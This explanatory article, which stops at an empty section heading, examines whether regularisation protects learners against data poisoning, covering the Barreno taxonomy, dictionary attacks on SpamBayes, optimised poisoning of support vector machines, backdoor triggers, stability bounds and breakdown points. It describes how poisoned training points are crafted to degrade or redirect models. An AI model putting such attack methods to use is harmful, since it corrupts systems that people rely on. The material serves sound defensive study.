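# Regularisation as a defence against data poisoning

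## Poisoned training data and the proposal to regularise

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters records so that a model trained on them errs to the attacker's advantage. Regularisation, an older idea from statistics, adds a penalty on complex prediction functions to the quantity that a learning algorithm minimises, so the algorithm picks a complex function only if it fits the data much better than a simple one. Statisticians use it when data are scarce or noisy. In 2006 five computer scientists, then at Berkeley, suggested that the same penalty might protect a system against poisoning.

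### Learning from records that an attacker can write

The running example of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, is a network intrusion detector. It receives network events and labels each one normal or intrusion. To build it by supervised learning, a developer collects n past events x with their correct labels y and chooses a family of candidate functions, say all linear ones. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a prediction is: it is zero for a correct answer and grows with the error, as the squared error (f(x) − y)² does. The algorithm then searches the family for the function with the smallest average loss on the training set:

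$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A small training loss is useful only if future data come from the same distribution as past data, an assumption known as stationarity. An attacker who writes part of the training set deliberately violates this assumption, often without having to break into the system. Spam filters, for example, retrain on incoming mail, which anyone can send. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a toy example in which a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur can't distinguish the two, so once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it lets the pitch through. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of the field by Biggio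 and Roli, includes a cruder, real case, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours because it had picked up racist abuse from the people talking to it.

### The 2006 taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. The first is how the attacker influences the model. A causative attack, the only kind that counts as poisoning, changes the training data, whereas an exploratory attack probes the finished model for mistakes. The second axis is the harm done. An integrity attack gets intrusions past a detector that otherwise works normally, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the detector becomes effectively unusable. The third axis is specificity, which they treated as a spectrum from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any input will do.

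The causative half of the scheme has four cells. Later researchers mostly use other names for them, and the match is loose in places.

| Causative attack | What the attacker wants from an intrusion detector | Nearest term today |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, targeted | One particular intrusion gets through | Targeted poisoning |
| Integrity, indiscriminate | Some intrusion gets through, no matter which | Backdoor, in part |
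| Availability, targeted | The system becomes useless for one person or service | Targeted poisoning |
| Availability, indiscriminate | The detector becomes useless for everyone | Indiscriminate poisoning |

Backdoors don't fit neatly into the grid. A backdoor is a planted association that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an example that Biggio and Roli reproduce, the model classifies a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign. They class backdoors as integrity attacks because the model behaves normally on all other inputs. On the third axis, backdoors fall in the middle because the attacker targets any stop sign that carries the trigger, not a particular one.

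Two terms can confuse readers of the older papers because their usage has shifted. By 2010 the Berkeley group described availability attacks as working mainly through false alarms, which is a narrower sense than the one above. Some authors also call an attack "targeted" when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, regardless of which inputs produce it.

### The regularised objective

As a defence against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed to constrain the functions that the learner considers, by adding a term to the sum of the losses:

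$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f) \right\}$$

J(f) is the penalty and λ is its strength. When λ = 0, the formula reduces to minimising the loss. As λ grows, the data have less influence on the solution, until the penalty alone determines it.

The proposal's one example of J was the sum of the squares of the function's parameters. For a linear function with weights w₁, …, w_d, this is the L2 penalty, Σwⱼ². The usual alternative is the L1 penalty, Σ|wⱼ|, which differs most from L2 near zero. The pull of the L2 penalty on a weight halves when the weight halves, so small weights keep shrinking but rarely reach zero. The L1 pull stays the same however small the weight gets, so a feature that cannot lower the loss by at least λ per unit of weight gets a weight of exactly zero and has no effect on the model's output. With squared-error loss, the L2 version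 is ridge regression and the L1 version is the LASSO.

From here on, the training set has n points, of which the attacker controls m, so the poison fraction is ε = m/n. A larger λ always means a more constrained model. Published papers do not all follow this convention, and a reader who overlooks the differences can misread a result as its opposite. Work on support vector machines usually puts the constant on the loss term and calls it C, which is roughly 1/λ, so a large C means a weak penalty. Some papers write the strength as e^λ, in which case λ = 0 means a strength of 1, and a negative λ is valid and means a weak penalty. The 2006 formula sums the losses, while many later ones average them. A given λ in the sum corresponds to λ/n in the average, so under a sum the same λ has less effect as the training set grows.

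### Two reasons, one cost and no test

Barreno and colleagues gave two reasons why the penalty should help. One is that it smooths the solution, which removes complexity that an adversary might exploit. They presumably had in mind a decision boundary that can bend around a handful of planted points. If the penalty discourages sharp bends strongly enough, a few points can no longer create their own region in the middle of legitimate data.

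The other reason is that a penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which parameter values are likely. The L2 penalty corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero. A developer who knows more can choose a more informative prior. The 2006 paper suggests using an expert's guess or correlations from a related dataset, and the current practice of keeping a model near its pretrained weights is similar. An attacker can influence the model only through the data, so the more the prior determines, the less the attacker can change.

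The second reason seems stronger, because under the right conditions it gives a mathematical limit on how far one point can pull the model. The first depends on the kind of attack. Smoothing should weaken an attack that relies on a kink in the boundary, but not necessarily one that tilts the whole boundary or plants a simple rule. The same group later noticed cases where a more complex model helps the defender. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues pointed out that a model of single words cannot tell real text from text generated with word-pair statistics, while a model of three-word sequences can. Their cases concern exploratory attacks, so they do not refute the argument about poisoning, but they do count against any general rule that simpler models are safer.

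Those who proposed regularisation recognised from the start that the penalty treats legitimate and poisoned points alike, so reducing the attacker's influence also reduces that of legitimate data. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, strengthens the learner's prior, which makes it harder to mislead but less able to adapt to its data.

In their table of defences, Barreno and colleagues list regularisation against all four types of causative attack, along with randomisation against the two targeted types. That is a sweeping claim for a single added term, but they labelled this part of the paper speculative, left its efficacy to future research and ran no experiment on it. The paper's one worked-out result concerns a different learner, a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past data, which flags anything outside as anomalous and retrains on whatever falls inside. If N honest points initially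 support the sphere, an attacker who wants to shift it by D radii needs at least N(e^D − 1) points. For one radius and a thousand honest points, that is about 1,700. The derivation contains no λ, but the old points hold the sphere in place much as a prior would. They also have the same drawback, since a sphere that never discards old data grows steadily worse at following innocent changes, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

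### A narrower claim, and a regularised filter that failed

Later claims from the same group of researchers are more modest. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), credits regularisation only when combined with certain loss functions. The combination can give "bounded influence", meaning that a small contamination, however extreme, changes the result by a limited amount. The 2010 article repeats this, citing theoretical work by Christmann and Steinwart. In 2011 Huang and colleagues named two general strategies against causative attacks, removing malicious data and hardening the learning algorithm. Their example of the second was robust statistics, not a regularisation penalty.

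The 2010 article also includes a small experiment that in effect tests a regularised learner, though that was not its purpose. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam and smooths the scores with a prior, which Barreno and colleagues describe as a penalty with λ = 1. They attacked the filter with emails containing an entire dictionary. When the user correctly files these emails as spam, the filter raises the spam score of every word in them. About ten attack emails were used, making up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages. The filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail before the attack. This fell to 66% when the attacker used an ordinary English dictionary, 47% with a list of 90,000 words common on Usenet, and 4.6% when the emails covered every possible word.

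The filter therefore collapsed despite the penalty. Huang and colleagues attribute this to most words being rare. A rare word's score depends on few honest messages, so a handful of poisoned ones can move it. A prior of weight 1 does little against ten messages that all contain the word. This is evidence against a weak penalty, but the experiment did not raise λ to test a strong one.

The group's preferred remedy was to test each new message and discard those that made the filter less accurate. This caught every dictionary email, but when the attacker wanted to block one specific future message, it caught only 25% of the attack emails, even if the attacker knew every word of that message. Poison aimed at a single target barely changes the filter's overall accuracy, which is one reason to want a defence inside the learning algorithm itself.

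### Computing the worst case

A dictionary email is a clever guess at what will do damage. To find out how bad things can get, researchers compute the attack. Biggio and Roli set this out as two nested optimisation problems. Write D_c for the clean training points, D_p for the m poisoned ones, and D_val for a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the damage. With the penalty written out, the attacker solves

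$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \Big\{ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c \cup D_p} \ell(f_w(x), y) + \lambda J(w) \Big\}$$

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training run. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned points to maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on chosen inputs paired with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them. The penalty is part of the inner problem, so an attacker who knows λ accounts for it when choosing the points.

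Solving this by brute force would mean retraining the model for every candidate set of points. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) is an early systematic treatment that avoids this. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes to leave a wide margin on either side, and its solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves a little. Biggio and colleagues used this to calculate which direction to move a poisoned point to raise the validation loss. Their procedure copies a point from the class under attack, flips its label, moves it a small step in the best direction, updates the trained model, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

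The attack was tested on images of handwritten digits, 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs shown, a single poisoned image (an ε of about 1%) raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The optimised image did far more harm than the same image with only its label flipped. The error kept climbing as more poisoned images were added, though results varied considerably between runs.

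This result is a limited warning for the 2006 proposal. A support vector machine is a regularised learner, and one poisoned point in a hundred badly damaged it. But Biggio and colleagues kept C at 1 throughout, so the experiment can't settle whether a stronger penalty would have helped. They were also fitting 784 weights, one per pixel, to 100 images, and with so little data a statistician might want a stronger penalty even without an attacker. The outer problem also has many local peaks and the procedure climbs one of them, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. A defence that survives a computed attack may therefore still fail against one found by a better optimiser.

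### What the attacker may know and change

These results depend heavily on what the researcher assumes the attacker knows and can do. Biggio and Roli classify an attacker's knowledge by whether it covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its objective, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. One with less knowledge collects similar data, trains a substitute model and makes poison for it, in the hope that the poison also works on the real model. Huang and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows at least the algorithm, following the old rule in cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Relying on a secret λ would go against that advice.

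They separate two models of what the attacker may change. Under insertion, the attacker adds a small number of points and can choose each one freely, as a spammer does. Under alteration, the attacker can change every point, but only slightly. Their example of alteration is an attack on a detector that monitors traffic volumes on a backbone network. An attacker who added enough traffic during training to raise the average load on the links by 10% increased the chance that a later flood would go undetected from under 4% to 28%. Most work on regularisation and poisoning assumes insertion, and m and ε refer to that model.

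The effect of an attack also depends on who chooses the labels and how far out a poisoned point may lie. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker choose the labels, which they call an important practical limitation because in many systems a trusted person does the labelling. For the linear support vector machine, they found that the validation error grows without limit as the poisoned point moves outwards, so they had to confine the point to a box to get an answer.

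As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that in general no learner can guarantee an error rate of r or less once an attacker freely controls a fraction r/(1 + r) of the training data. For a 5% error rate, that fraction is just under 4.8%. The limit applies to any defence, including regularisation with any choice of λ.

Below that limit, the 2006 table is a conjecture with no stated conditions. Whether a penalty on complexity protects the model may depend on the loss used with it, the size of λ relative to n and m, how far a poisoned point can lie from honest ones, and whether the attack needs a complicated function at all.

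## How a penalty limits the pull of a poisoned point

Suppose an attacker replaces a few training points and the developer retrains the model. If the new weights are almost the same as the old ones, the attacker has gained little, whatever the replacement points contain. Learning theorists call this property stability. For a convex loss with an L2 penalty, the distance the weights can move has an explicit limit in terms of λ and the poison fraction ε. This result supplies the conditions that the 2006 proposal lacked.

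The underlying theory comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), who proved in *Stability and Generalization* that a low error on the training data implies a low error on new data when no single training point matters much. Their strictest definition, uniform stability, limits how much removing a training point can change the loss, for every possible training set, removed point and test input. It therefore covers points that an adversary has picked, even though Bousquet and Elisseeff did not have attackers in mind and assumed randomly drawn data.

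Average stability, which is weaker, would not be enough. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest training points, is very stable on average because a randomly chosen training point is rarely close enough to a randomly chosen input to affect its label. But Bousquet and Elisseeff report only a trivial uniform bound for it, as large as the whole range of the labels. An attacker who wants to change the label of a particular input can exploit the difference between average and worst-case stability by planting training points right next to that input.

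*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, relates a learner's error under poisoning to its stability. It measures instability as how often an attacker who changes a given share of the training set could alter the learner's prediction on a random test input. The learner's error under poisoning is at least the larger of this frequency and its clean error, and at most their sum. Up to a factor of two, resisting targeted poisoning is therefore the same as being both stable and accurate. Stability alone is not enough, because even a model that ignores its training data is stable.

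### Deriving the bound

The algebra is simplest with the average loss and half the squared length of the weights:

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Here z = (x, y) is a training point, ℓ(w; z) is the loss on it when the model has weights w, and ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of Σwⱼ². The factor of ½ is there only to make the gradient of the penalty λw.

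The loss must be convex in w, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Its slope in w must also never exceed some number L, so moving the weights by a distance d changes the loss on any one training point by at most Ld.

A convex function can have a flat bottom, where the slightest tilt moves the lowest point from one end to the other, so convexity alone does not make the model stable. The L2 penalty prevents this by adding curvature λ in every direction, which makes the function λ-strongly convex. At a distance d from its minimum, its slope is then at least λd. An attacker who wants to move the minimum by d must therefore plant enough points to cancel a slope of that size, and each point can contribute only a limited amount.

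To turn this into a number, let w be the minimum of F for the clean data, and let w′ be the minimum of F′, the same objective after the attacker has replaced m of the n points. Each replacement takes away one loss term, with slope at most L, and adds another, also with slope at most L. Both carry the factor 1/n, so at any weights v

$$\|\nabla F'(v) - \nabla F(v)\| \le \frac{2Lm}{n}$$

At w′ the slope of F′ is zero, because w′ is its minimum. The slope of the clean objective F at w′ is then at most 2Lm/n. Strong convexity says that this same slope is at least λ‖w′ − w‖. Putting the two together gives

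$$\|w' - w\| \le \frac{2Lm}{\lambda n} = \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate give this short proof for a single replaced point in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009). They were interested in privacy, because if one person's record can move the weights only slightly, a little random noise hides whether that record was there. Their proof needs a loss without kinks. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare values of the objective instead of slopes, which lets them include the kinked hinge loss used in support vector machines. They also write the penalty without the factor of 1/2 and remove a point instead of replacing it. In the notation above, removing a point moves the weights by at most L/(λn). Replacing a point combines a removal and an addition, so it moves the weights by at most twice that.

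The comparison so far is with a training set in which m honest points replace the poisoned ones. The limit is the same if a developer compares instead with a model trained on the n − m honest points alone. The poisoned points contribute a slope of at most Lε, and including them slightly reduces the honest points' weight in the average, which changes the slope by at most another Lε.

The 2006 formula sums the losses, so the bound becomes Lm/λ, which does not depend on n. At a given λ, the maximum pull of one planted point is therefore the same however many honest points there are.

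### Predictions that an attacker cannot flip

For a linear classifier, limiting the weights also limits every prediction. The classifier computes a score w·x, with no added constant (intercept), and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The slope of the hinge loss in w is either zero or −yx (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014). The slope of the logistic loss is −yx times a number between zero and one. If no input is longer than R, neither slope can be longer than R, so L = R for both losses.

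The score of a test input x changes by (w′ − w)·x, which is at most the length of the weight change times the length of x:

$$|w' \cdot x - w \cdot x| \le \frac{2R^2\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

If the score is further from zero than this bound, its sign is the same with and without the poison. Even an attacker who knows the test input and everything about the model, including λ, cannot flip the answer. The inequality is symmetric between the clean and poisoned models, so a developer who has only the possibly poisoned model can apply it to that model's scores. The developer needs an upper limit on ε but need not know which points are poisoned.

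If inputs have length at most 1, the poison fraction is 3% and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 2 × 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.6. In logistic regression, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 65%, so every prediction more confident than that is safe.

With λ = 0.001 the threshold rises to 60, which no prediction can reach, so the inequality still holds but guarantees nothing. The threshold is out of reach because the penalty also limits the length of the weights. All-zero weights have a hinge loss of 1 on every point and no penalty, so their objective is 1. The trained weights minimise the objective, so theirs is at most 1. It follows that (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ 1 and no score exceeds √(2/λ), which is about 45. For the logistic loss the limit is about 37.

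A threshold below the ceiling may still be too high to be useful. The hinge loss stops decreasing once a correct score reaches 1, so a threshold well above 1 will usually protect few inputs. To bring the threshold below 1, λ has to exceed 2R²ε, which is 0.06 in the example.

Raising λ above R² protects no additional predictions. Once λ reaches R², every training point has a score of at most 1 and the hinge-loss solution is the average of yx divided by λ, so the scores and the threshold both shrink in proportion to 1/λ. The useful range for λ runs from somewhere above 2R²ε up to R², and it is empty when ε reaches one half. The bound is also exact at the upper end of this range. If yx was the same vector of length R for all m replaced points, and the attacker's points have the opposite yx, the weights move by exactly 2Rε/λ.

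At this strength a support vector machine acts as a vote in which each training point's weight is fixed by its similarity to the test input. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this to count exactly how many labels an attacker would have to flip. The method adds up the votes that support the prediction, largest first, until the sum passes half the winning margin, and the number of votes added is the number of flips needed. Suppose 600 equal votes favour the answer and 400 oppose it. The margin is 200 and each flip reduces it by 2, so the attacker needs 101 flips to reverse the answer. The general threshold also gives about 100 points if the votes have the maximum possible size. With smaller votes it is lower than the exact count, because it also allows for attackers who plant new inputs with larger votes.

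Biggio and colleagues poisoned a support vector machine trained with C = 1 and the summed hinge loss. Leaving aside the intercept in their model, the bound allows a single poisoned point to move a score by as much as 2R². Even for images scaled to length 1, that is twice the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero, so the bound does not guarantee that one poisoned image in a hundred would be harmless.

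In a small example from *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained logistic regression on 16 points from each of two classes and added one poisoned point where it raised the error most. Without a penalty, the poisoned point moved the decision boundary well away from its position on clean data. With an L2 penalty of strength 20, the boundary moved only slightly, and the error was nearly the same wherever they put the poisoned point.

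The guarantee applies to individual inputs, so a small change in the weights can still cause many errors if many inputs lie close to the boundary.

### The penalty must keep pace with the poison

Everything above depends on the ratio ε/λ, so what counts as a strong penalty depends on the attacker. A developer who tunes λ for accuracy on clean data does not take the attacker into account. The penalty works like a prior, which a learner needs less when it has more data, so the λ that gives the best clean accuracy usually falls as n grows.

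*Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021), a paper on private learning, gives a formula in one case for the λ that minimises the bound on excess loss. This λ is proportional to 1/√(1 + an), where a depends on the privacy level and the number of weights, so for large n it falls like 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff needed λ to stay well above 1/√n for their result about new data to be informative, and they knew of no theory to guarantee that it does in practice.

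The table compares an attacker who always controls 3% of the data with one who can plant only three points, assuming λ is exactly 1/√n and R = 1.

| Training points n | λ = 1/√n | Threshold, 3% poisoned | Threshold, 3 points poisoned | Ceiling on hinge-loss scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.06 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 60 | 0.006 | 45 |

More data help against a fixed number of poisoned points, even though λ shrinks, but if the poisoned fraction is fixed, the guarantee gets worse as the dataset grows and eventually disappears. The second case seems more realistic when a system learns from a public source, such as incoming mail or user feedback, where attackers maintain their share as the volume grows. A penalty that looked reasonable on a small dataset can then be far too weak on a large one, and a test on clean data will not reveal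 the weakness.

### Which directions the penalty protects

The bound assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the penalty restricts the size of the change but not its direction, and an attacker will look for a direction in which the model changes easily. The influence function, an old tool from statistics, identifies those directions. It estimates how far the trained weights move when one training point z counts slightly more in training.

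With extra weight t on z, the minimum satisfies ∇F(w) + t∇ℓ(w; z) = 0. Differentiating this equation in t, at t = 0, gives the influence of z on the weights:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(w; z)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They point out that removing a point is the same as setting t = −1/n, so one can estimate the effect without retraining. Adding a poisoned point corresponds roughly to t = 1/n. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues derive the same expression for a batch of poisoned points whose weight grows from zero to one, with the penalty as a separate term.

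In a direction where the average loss has curvature s, a slope of size g moves the weights in proportion to g/s without a penalty and g/(s + λ) with one. For λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the multiplier on g from 100 to about 9 where the curvature is 0.01, but only from 1 to 0.91 where the curvature is 1. With the penalty, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/λ, which is 10 here. The stability bound comes from using this maximum in every direction, as if the honest data added no curvature.

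In a linear model trained on squared error, the curvature s along a given direction is essentially the average squared size of the clean inputs in that direction. Logistic loss works similarly, except that points the model classifies with confidence contribute less. Low curvature therefore usually means that the clean data hardly vary in that direction. The rare words that made SpamBayes fail are an example. In an unpenalised linear model, a few poisoned messages can give such a word a very large weight. The penalty acts as though the clean data varied by an extra λ in every direction, which makes a large difference for a rare word.

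The penalty makes little difference to the weight of a common word. Honest data already largely determine that weight, so an attacker needs to control a substantial share of the training set to shift it. Against an attacker with such a share, a λ of 0.1 reduces the effect by only 9%. Halving the effect would require λ = 1, which would also reduce what the model learns from honest data along the same direction.

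Unlike the stability bound, influence functions give only estimates. They treat the poisoned points as a small disturbance and ignore how H changes as more are added. With the hinge loss, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula reduces to the slope divided by λ and omits the resistance from clean points at the kink.

Influence estimates are still good enough to find predictions that depend on only a few training points. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a search that sums these estimates to find the smallest set of training points whose removal would flip a given prediction. In text classification with regularised linear models, the search often found fairly small sets. Ordinary regularisation therefore leaves some predictions dependent on a few examples, which presumably makes them easier targets for poisoning too.

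The matrix H + λI also appears in recent work on language models, where λ can serve a different purpose. *Steering by Influence* (2026), for example, adds λI to an approximation of H to make it invertible. This "damping" is part of the influence estimate and need not match any penalty used in training, so a damped estimate that shows little influence is not evidence that the model itself resisted poisoning.

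### The equivalence with a robust support vector machine

The stability bound starts with a penalised learner and asks how robust it is. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, started from robustness and arrived at the penalty. They considered a support vector machine with no penalty and an imaginary opponent who may shift each training input xᵢ by some δᵢ, as long as the shifts add up to a total length of at most c. The learner picks the weights w and intercept b that do best against the worst such shifts:

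$$\min_{w,b} \; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big)$$

They proved that this problem is equivalent to ordinary regularised training, with no opponent in it:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \Big\{ c\,\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big) \Big\}$$

The proof follows from a limit on each shift: moving an input by δ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, because its hinge loss is already positive and rises with every further step. The theorem therefore requires that no straight boundary separate the two classes perfectly, which guarantees that such a point exists. If the classes are separable, c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage.

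Dividing the objective by n makes the penalty strength c/n, which is the average distance by which the opponent can move a training input. Xu and colleagues note that penalising the length of w, as here, is equivalent to penalising its square after a change in the strength. Other penalties correspond to other ways of measuring the shifts. An L1 penalty, for instance, corresponds to a limit on the total shift when each shift is measured by its largest change in any single feature.

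The result offers some protection against a real attacker who alters inputs slightly. If the attacker's shifts total at most c, the imaginary opponent could move the altered inputs back to their original positions. The regularised objective is therefore at least as large as the total hinge loss on the original data, so the value reached in training is an upper bound on that loss.

An attacker who inserts points differs from the imaginary opponent, who never changes a label. A poisoner can leave an input where it is, using none of the budget, and attach the wrong label to it. An inserted point also has no clean original from which to measure a shift. One could treat it as a clean point with the same label that has been moved, but each such point may use up to 2R of the budget, so the budget has to grow in proportion to m. With R = 1, covering 30 such points would require c = 60.

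The ceiling applies to the total loss on the training data, which can stay low even when an attacker flips the one prediction they are targeting. So the stability bound is the relevant result for a targeted attack that inserts points.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The no-flip guarantee needs all of the following:

- The loss is convex in the weights. Deep networks do not satisfy this, so the proof does not carry over to them.
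- The penalty covers every weight. An unpenalised intercept leaves one direction without the added curvature, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include it. A developer can avoid the problem by adding a constant feature to every input and penalising its weight like the others, at the price of a slightly larger R.
- The developer fixes λ in advance. If the developer chooses λ by looking at the poisoned data, the attacker can influence that choice, and the clean and poisoned runs no longer minimise objectives with the same penalty.
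- Training reaches the minimum of the objective on one complete dataset.
- The inputs have bounded length, and the loss has bounded slope.

Systems that learn continuously from a stream of data do not meet the condition about reaching the minimum. An attacker can watch such a model and adapt each poisoned point to its current state. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, found that earlier certificates all assumed an attacker who poisons the dataset once, before training. They compute separate limits for the adaptive case, including for linear classifiers that use regularisation. They choose the regularisation strength by weighing the loss on clean data against the worst-case loss.

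The limit on input length, R, has a large effect because the threshold depends on R². A hundred features that each range from 0 to 1 allow an R of 10, which raises the threshold in the first example from 0.6 to 60 if λ stays at 0.1. Shrinking all inputs by the same factor doesn't help by itself, since the honest signal shrinks too and only the ratio R²/λ matters, but scaling down only unusually long inputs does. In a linear filter that records each word as present or absent, an honest email with 100 different words has length 10, while a dictionary email with 90,000 words has length 300. Scaling the dictionary email down to length 10 reduces its pull on each word's weight by a factor of 30.

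A bounded slope matters because a training point can pull on the weights only through the slope of the loss. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) draws a related contrast for training spread over many machines. An attacker who controls a machine can send any update, whereas poisoned data on an honest machine still pass through the loss function, which allows tighter stability bounds. But the loss function restrains a poisoned point only if the loss has a bounded slope, as the hinge and logistic losses do. The slope of squared error grows in proportion to the error, so a planted label pulls harder the further it lies from the prediction.

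## Squared error and sparse penalties under attack

A line through the origin with a single weight w is enough to show how much harm the unlimited slope of squared error can do. Ridge regression minimises the average of ½(y − wx)² plus the penalty (λ/2)w², which gives

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + n\lambda}$$

Suppose there are 99 honest points with x equal to 1 or −1 and y = x, so that the correct slope is 1, and set λ = 0.1. If the hundredth point is also honest, ridge regression gives a slope of 0.91. If an attacker instead plants the point (1, −1000), which has an ordinary input but an absurd label, the numerator becomes 99 − 1000 = −901 and the denominator 100 + 10 = 110, so the slope is −8.2. Without the penalty it would be −9.0. The penalty only divides the slope by 1.1, and an attacker can offset that with a label a tenth larger. Holding the slope at −1 would take a λ of about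 8, which on clean data would shrink the slope from 1 to 0.11.

The attacker can also move the input. The point (10, −10) has a much less extreme label, but it adds −100 to the numerator and 100 to the denominator, so the slope falls to about zero with or without the penalty. Statisticians call a point with an unusual input a leverage point. This one adds as much to Σx² as a hundred honest points, so the 10 that the penalty adds to the denominator has little effect.

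If absolute error, |y − wx|, replaces squared error, the slope of the loss in w is always x or −x, however wrong the label. For a given x, a label that is off by a thousand therefore produces no steeper a slope than one that is off by two.

| Hundredth point | Squared error, no penalty | Squared error, λ = 0.1 | Absolute error, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| (1, −1000) | −9.0 | −8.2 | 1 |
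| (10, −10) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| (200, −200,000) | −998 | −997 | −10 |

In the last row, the planted point pulls with a force of 200 against 99 from the honest points. Without the penalty, the line would go through the planted point, with a slope of −1000. The same λ that was nearly useless with squared error removes 99% of the damage here. It still doesn't cap the damage, because the attacker can double the input to 400 and push the slope to −30.

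### Breakdown points

A standard measure of this kind of failure in robust statistics is an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate without limit. The median of n numbers has a breakdown point of about one half, while the mean has the worst possible value, 1/n.

Ridge regression also has a breakdown point of 1/n, because the formula above shows that the slope goes to minus infinity as the planted label does. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, proved the same for the LASSO. One outlier can send its weights to infinity even though the objective penalises large weights. They also showed that switching to absolute error or any other convex symmetric loss does not help, because the attacker can use a leverage point. Zuo (2023), in *Robust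 penalized least squares of depth trimmed residuals regression for high-dimensional data*, extended the result to nearly every penalty in common use, including the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties.

The 2006 proposal may still be useful for regression despite this result, because the breakdown point measures only whether the damage can be infinite, not how large it is for a given attack. It is 1/n whether λ is 0.001 or 1,000. It also assumes that the attacker can put a point anywhere, while most real systems can reject implausible values, such as a house price of minus a billion.

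If the developer clips every label to between −B and B, the penalty does limit the weights. Comparing them with all-zero weights, as for the hinge loss, shows that ‖w‖ is at most B/√λ. If the inputs also have length at most R, the slope of the squared error at the trained weights is at most RB(1 + R/√λ). For R = B = 1, this is about 4 when λ = 0.1 and about 33 when λ = 0.001, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. The stability bound therefore holds again, but it is looser by this factor, which grows as the penalty weakens.

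Alfons and colleagues proposed leaving out the worst-fitting points. Their method, sparse least trimmed squares, searches for the h points out of n that the LASSO can fit best and ignores the rest. With h at 75% of the data, the breakdown point rises to about 25%. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm starts from 500 random triples of points, fits a LASSO to each, keeps the h points with the smallest errors, and refits. It then repeats the last two steps on the ten most promising candidates until nothing changes.

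Trimming wastes clean data. Zuo cites an efficiency of just 7 or 8% for unpenalised least trimmed squares at its most cautious setting, which ignores half the data. At that efficiency, the estimator needs about thirteen times as much clean data as ordinary least squares to reach the same precision.

### What bounded influence requires

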